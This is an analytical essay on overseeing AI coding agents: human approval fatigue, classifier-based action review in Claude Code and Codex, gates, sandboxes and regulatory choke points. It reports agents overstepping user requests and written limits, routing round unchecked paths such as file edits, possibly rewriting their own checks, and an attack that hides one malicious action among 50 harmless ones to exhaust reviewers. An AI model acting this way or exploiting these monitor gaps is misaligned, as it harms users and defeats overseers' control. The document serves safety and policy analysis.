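A high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. If 10 actions in a million are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves more than 99.99% of all actions. Anthropic therefore paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

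Anthropic was promoting an automatic replacement for these requests, and the testers were not risking their own files, so real users may do better. Even so, the result makes human review of the check's alarms, 5,000 of them false, look much worse. If reviewers stop only 13.6% of the dangerous actions they see, they will stop about 1.3 of the 10 harmful ones. They might be more careful than people clicking through routine requests, though, because they would see only alarms, each with a reason attached.

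*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or reject each action themselves let through about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 46% when a model reviewed them. Overreach was common in this test, which may have kept participants more alert than a reviewer who sees one harmful action in 100,000.

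Yan also let some participants set rules in advance, such as "never" for deleting things. This group let through about 60% of the overreach. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then usually said yes when the agent asked.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reading permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites 2012 research in which few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing software.

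If a human reviewer's attention is limited, sending them more actions to check can let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer was sent every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent 64% of the actions. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. This attack succeeded 40% of the time against a policy that sent most routine actions for review.

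Turan chose the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so a company can't use the simulation to work out how many requests its staff can handle. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which Anthropic's testers suggest is far too generous.

People seem to supervise better when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions, though some of those rejections are probably about quality rather than safety. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve everything automatically in more than 40% of sessions, about twice the rate for new users. But they interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who have used it only about ten times. Interrupting works when an agent is slowly going off course, but it is too slow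 to stop a deletion that takes a second.

### When a model approves each action

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action. A fast filter checks each action first, and a slower model reasons about anything the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests on its own employees' sessions, the filter alone missed 6.6% of harmful actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. With the slower model added, the classifier missed 17% of harmful actions but blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones.

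On the million actions above, the filter alone would catch 9.3 of the 10 harmful actions and raise 85,000 false alarms. Both stages together would catch 8.3 and raise 4,000. Each day, using both stages would prevent 81,000 false alarms but let one more harmful action through.

A false alarm also does less harm when no person has to deal with it. Auto mode tells the agent why it blocked an action, and the agent usually finds another way to do its task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode turns to the user. Auto-review, the optional reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, works similarly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach. The other 720 would each interrupt someone under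 manual approval. Auto-review checks them instead and refuses 7. The agent finds a safer route in 4 of those cases and stops to ask the user in the other 3.

Anthropic and OpenAI both measured their own products. In an independent test, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling "my stale job" when several jobs had similar names. Auto mode did far worse:

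| Check and test | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode, Anthropic employees' sessions | 83% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Auto mode, dangerous commands from the tester study | 89% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Auto-review, invented cases of overreach | 90.3% | 0.9% of requests users had approved |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks | 19.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

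If the company checks only its 8,000 irreversible actions, it gets about 32 false alarms and 8 catches a day at the rates in the first row, and about 1,600 false alarms and 2 catches a day at the rates in the last row.

Neither row is a reliable forecast. The 83% comes from only 52 harmful actions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Ji and colleagues chose tasks that put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they say their results are not comparable with Anthropic's. Their test also came before the improvements Anthropic described in August, when the classifier began receiving more context, such as whether code was going to a public or a private repository.

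The two sets of results point to the same weakness. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. If a user says "clean up my branches", for example, the classifier can't tell from the command alone whether they want the shared copies deleted.

In *OSGuard* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, a purpose-built checker caught 21% of unsafe actions and the older model Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 48%. Stricter checks stop more attacks but interfere with ordinary work. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested guardrails verified in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Across six kinds of work, the guardrails reduced the share of direct attacks that succeeded from 59.9% to 2.5%, but they also reduced the agents' success on ordinary tasks from 60.2% to 24.3%.

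Automatic checks therefore look better than tired people for routine actions, but a careful person is still worth the delay for a few actions that could do severe damage. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review should not be treated as a guarantee of security.

### Checks that an agent can skip

All these error rates assume that the action reaches a check, and a written instruction does not provide one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists complaints from users whose coding agents saved or published changes despite written rules against it. In *Position*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) tested agents on 900 high-risk tasks with explicit limits. Adding publicly available safety "skills" reduced the share of tasks in which the agent continued despite the limits only from 63% to 58%.

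Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a one-page rules file with a gate, separate software that every request to a simulated service had to pass through. In 90 steps behind the gate, agents tried to cross a forbidden boundary 5 times, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. In 45 runs with no gate and a file of neutral text, forbidden requests reached the service 7 times. Because of a mistake in the set-up, Dhuri never tested the rules file without the gate at these boundaries, so the study doesn't show how well the file would have worked alone.

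A gate is unavoidable only if it covers every route to the same result. Covering them all is fairly easy when an agent has an order form and an email account, but much harder when it writes and runs code, because it can then make its own tools. Kaptein and colleagues point out that such an agent could also rewrite checks that run inside its own software.

An agent can also bypass a gate without trying to. Auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can normally reverse them. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the usual command for deleting stored data was sometimes missing, so agents edited the file that listed the data instead. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits that the classifier did not check, and 51 of those were unsafe.

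A sandbox closes many of these routes by limiting what the agent's code can reach, whatever the code does. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the sandbox as a technical boundary that the agent needs approval to cross. The agent can still do damage inside the boundary, for example by deleting a project's only copy of a file.

Code can also hide what an action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out temporary files and rebuilds a program. The same command will also delete the program's source code if a file it relies on in the current folder includes an instruction to do so, and a check that reads only the command can't detect this.

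Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, shows a second model what changed, and then keeps or discards the result. On 682 coding tasks, agents caused harm in 19.7% of tasks with no check, 14.8% to 18.8% with five checks that read only text, and 6.7% with Caper. One of the five used auto mode's design with other companies' models, so its score is weak evidence about the product Anthropic sells. In another test, the researchers hid the harm inside a tool and paired each dangerous task with a matching harmless one. The second model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks when it didn't see the report of what had changed, and 1.0% when it did.

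Caper's decisions typically took about three seconds, and the model calls cost about two cents a task. But Caper depends on being able to undo the trial run, and the purchasing agent can't place a trial order with a real supplier and then take it back.

Users can also make an otherwise unavoidable check optional, so a check that interrupts them too often can end up protecting nobody. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. By June, about 48% of command-line users had written a rule that let it run almost any command without asking, though auto mode now ignores such rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command that began with "python".

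### How many parties each control has to reach

Rules for deployers have to reach far more companies than a law on frontier models, which has to reach very few. Anthropic alone sells model access to thousands of customers. About 80% of the tool calls Anthropic sampled came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval. The others may have had safeguards that Anthropic couldn't see. Nobody has similar figures for agents built on downloaded models.

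Companies that make agent software can give many deployers an action check without persuading each of them to install one. Anthropic did this in August, when it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that auto mode later became the built-in default on every plan. Users can still choose another mode, and a fraudster can use different software.

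The number of services where actions take effect depends on the type of action. If the 100 retailers in the purchasing example use 12 banks, checks at those banks would cover all 4,000 agents. Actions on databases, email systems and websites don't pass through a similarly small group of services.

| Who refuses | Parties to reach | Reason to refuse | Power to refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | A handful at the frontier | Reputation and legal penalties, against lost sales | Strong on its own servers, none over downloaded copies |
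| Deployer | Thousands or more | Strong if it bears the loss, weak if strangers do | Strong over its own agents and accounts |
| Bank | Few | Depends on who pays for fraud and mistakes | Can hold a payment, within banking law and its contract |
| Supplier or website | Very many | Often weak, because it profits from the sale | Can usually turn a customer away, within limits such as discrimination law |

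The law can give firms both a reason to refuse an action and the power to do so. The Market Access Rule, for example, requires American stockbrokers to check orders. A similar rule requiring banks to check large payments by agents would apply to a manageable number of firms that regulators already supervise. It would also need to give some protection to banks that delay legitimate payments in good faith, because otherwise they might approve doubtful payments to avoid complaints.

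Other laws could make refusing harder. Warner's AI AGENT Act, for instance, includes a separate entrance for agents, which would probably limit when large platforms could turn away registered agents. Some limit is reasonable, because a platform might refuse a rival's shopping agent to protect its own sales and call it a safety measure. But lawmakers would have to specify which safety grounds still allow a refusal.

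The only practical place to block the deletion of a hospital's records is the hospital's own system. The hospital has good reason to install a check there and needs nobody's permission. A lack of money and skilled staff is more likely to stop it, so a regulator might achieve more by requiring the hospital's software suppliers to build in the check and turn it on by default.
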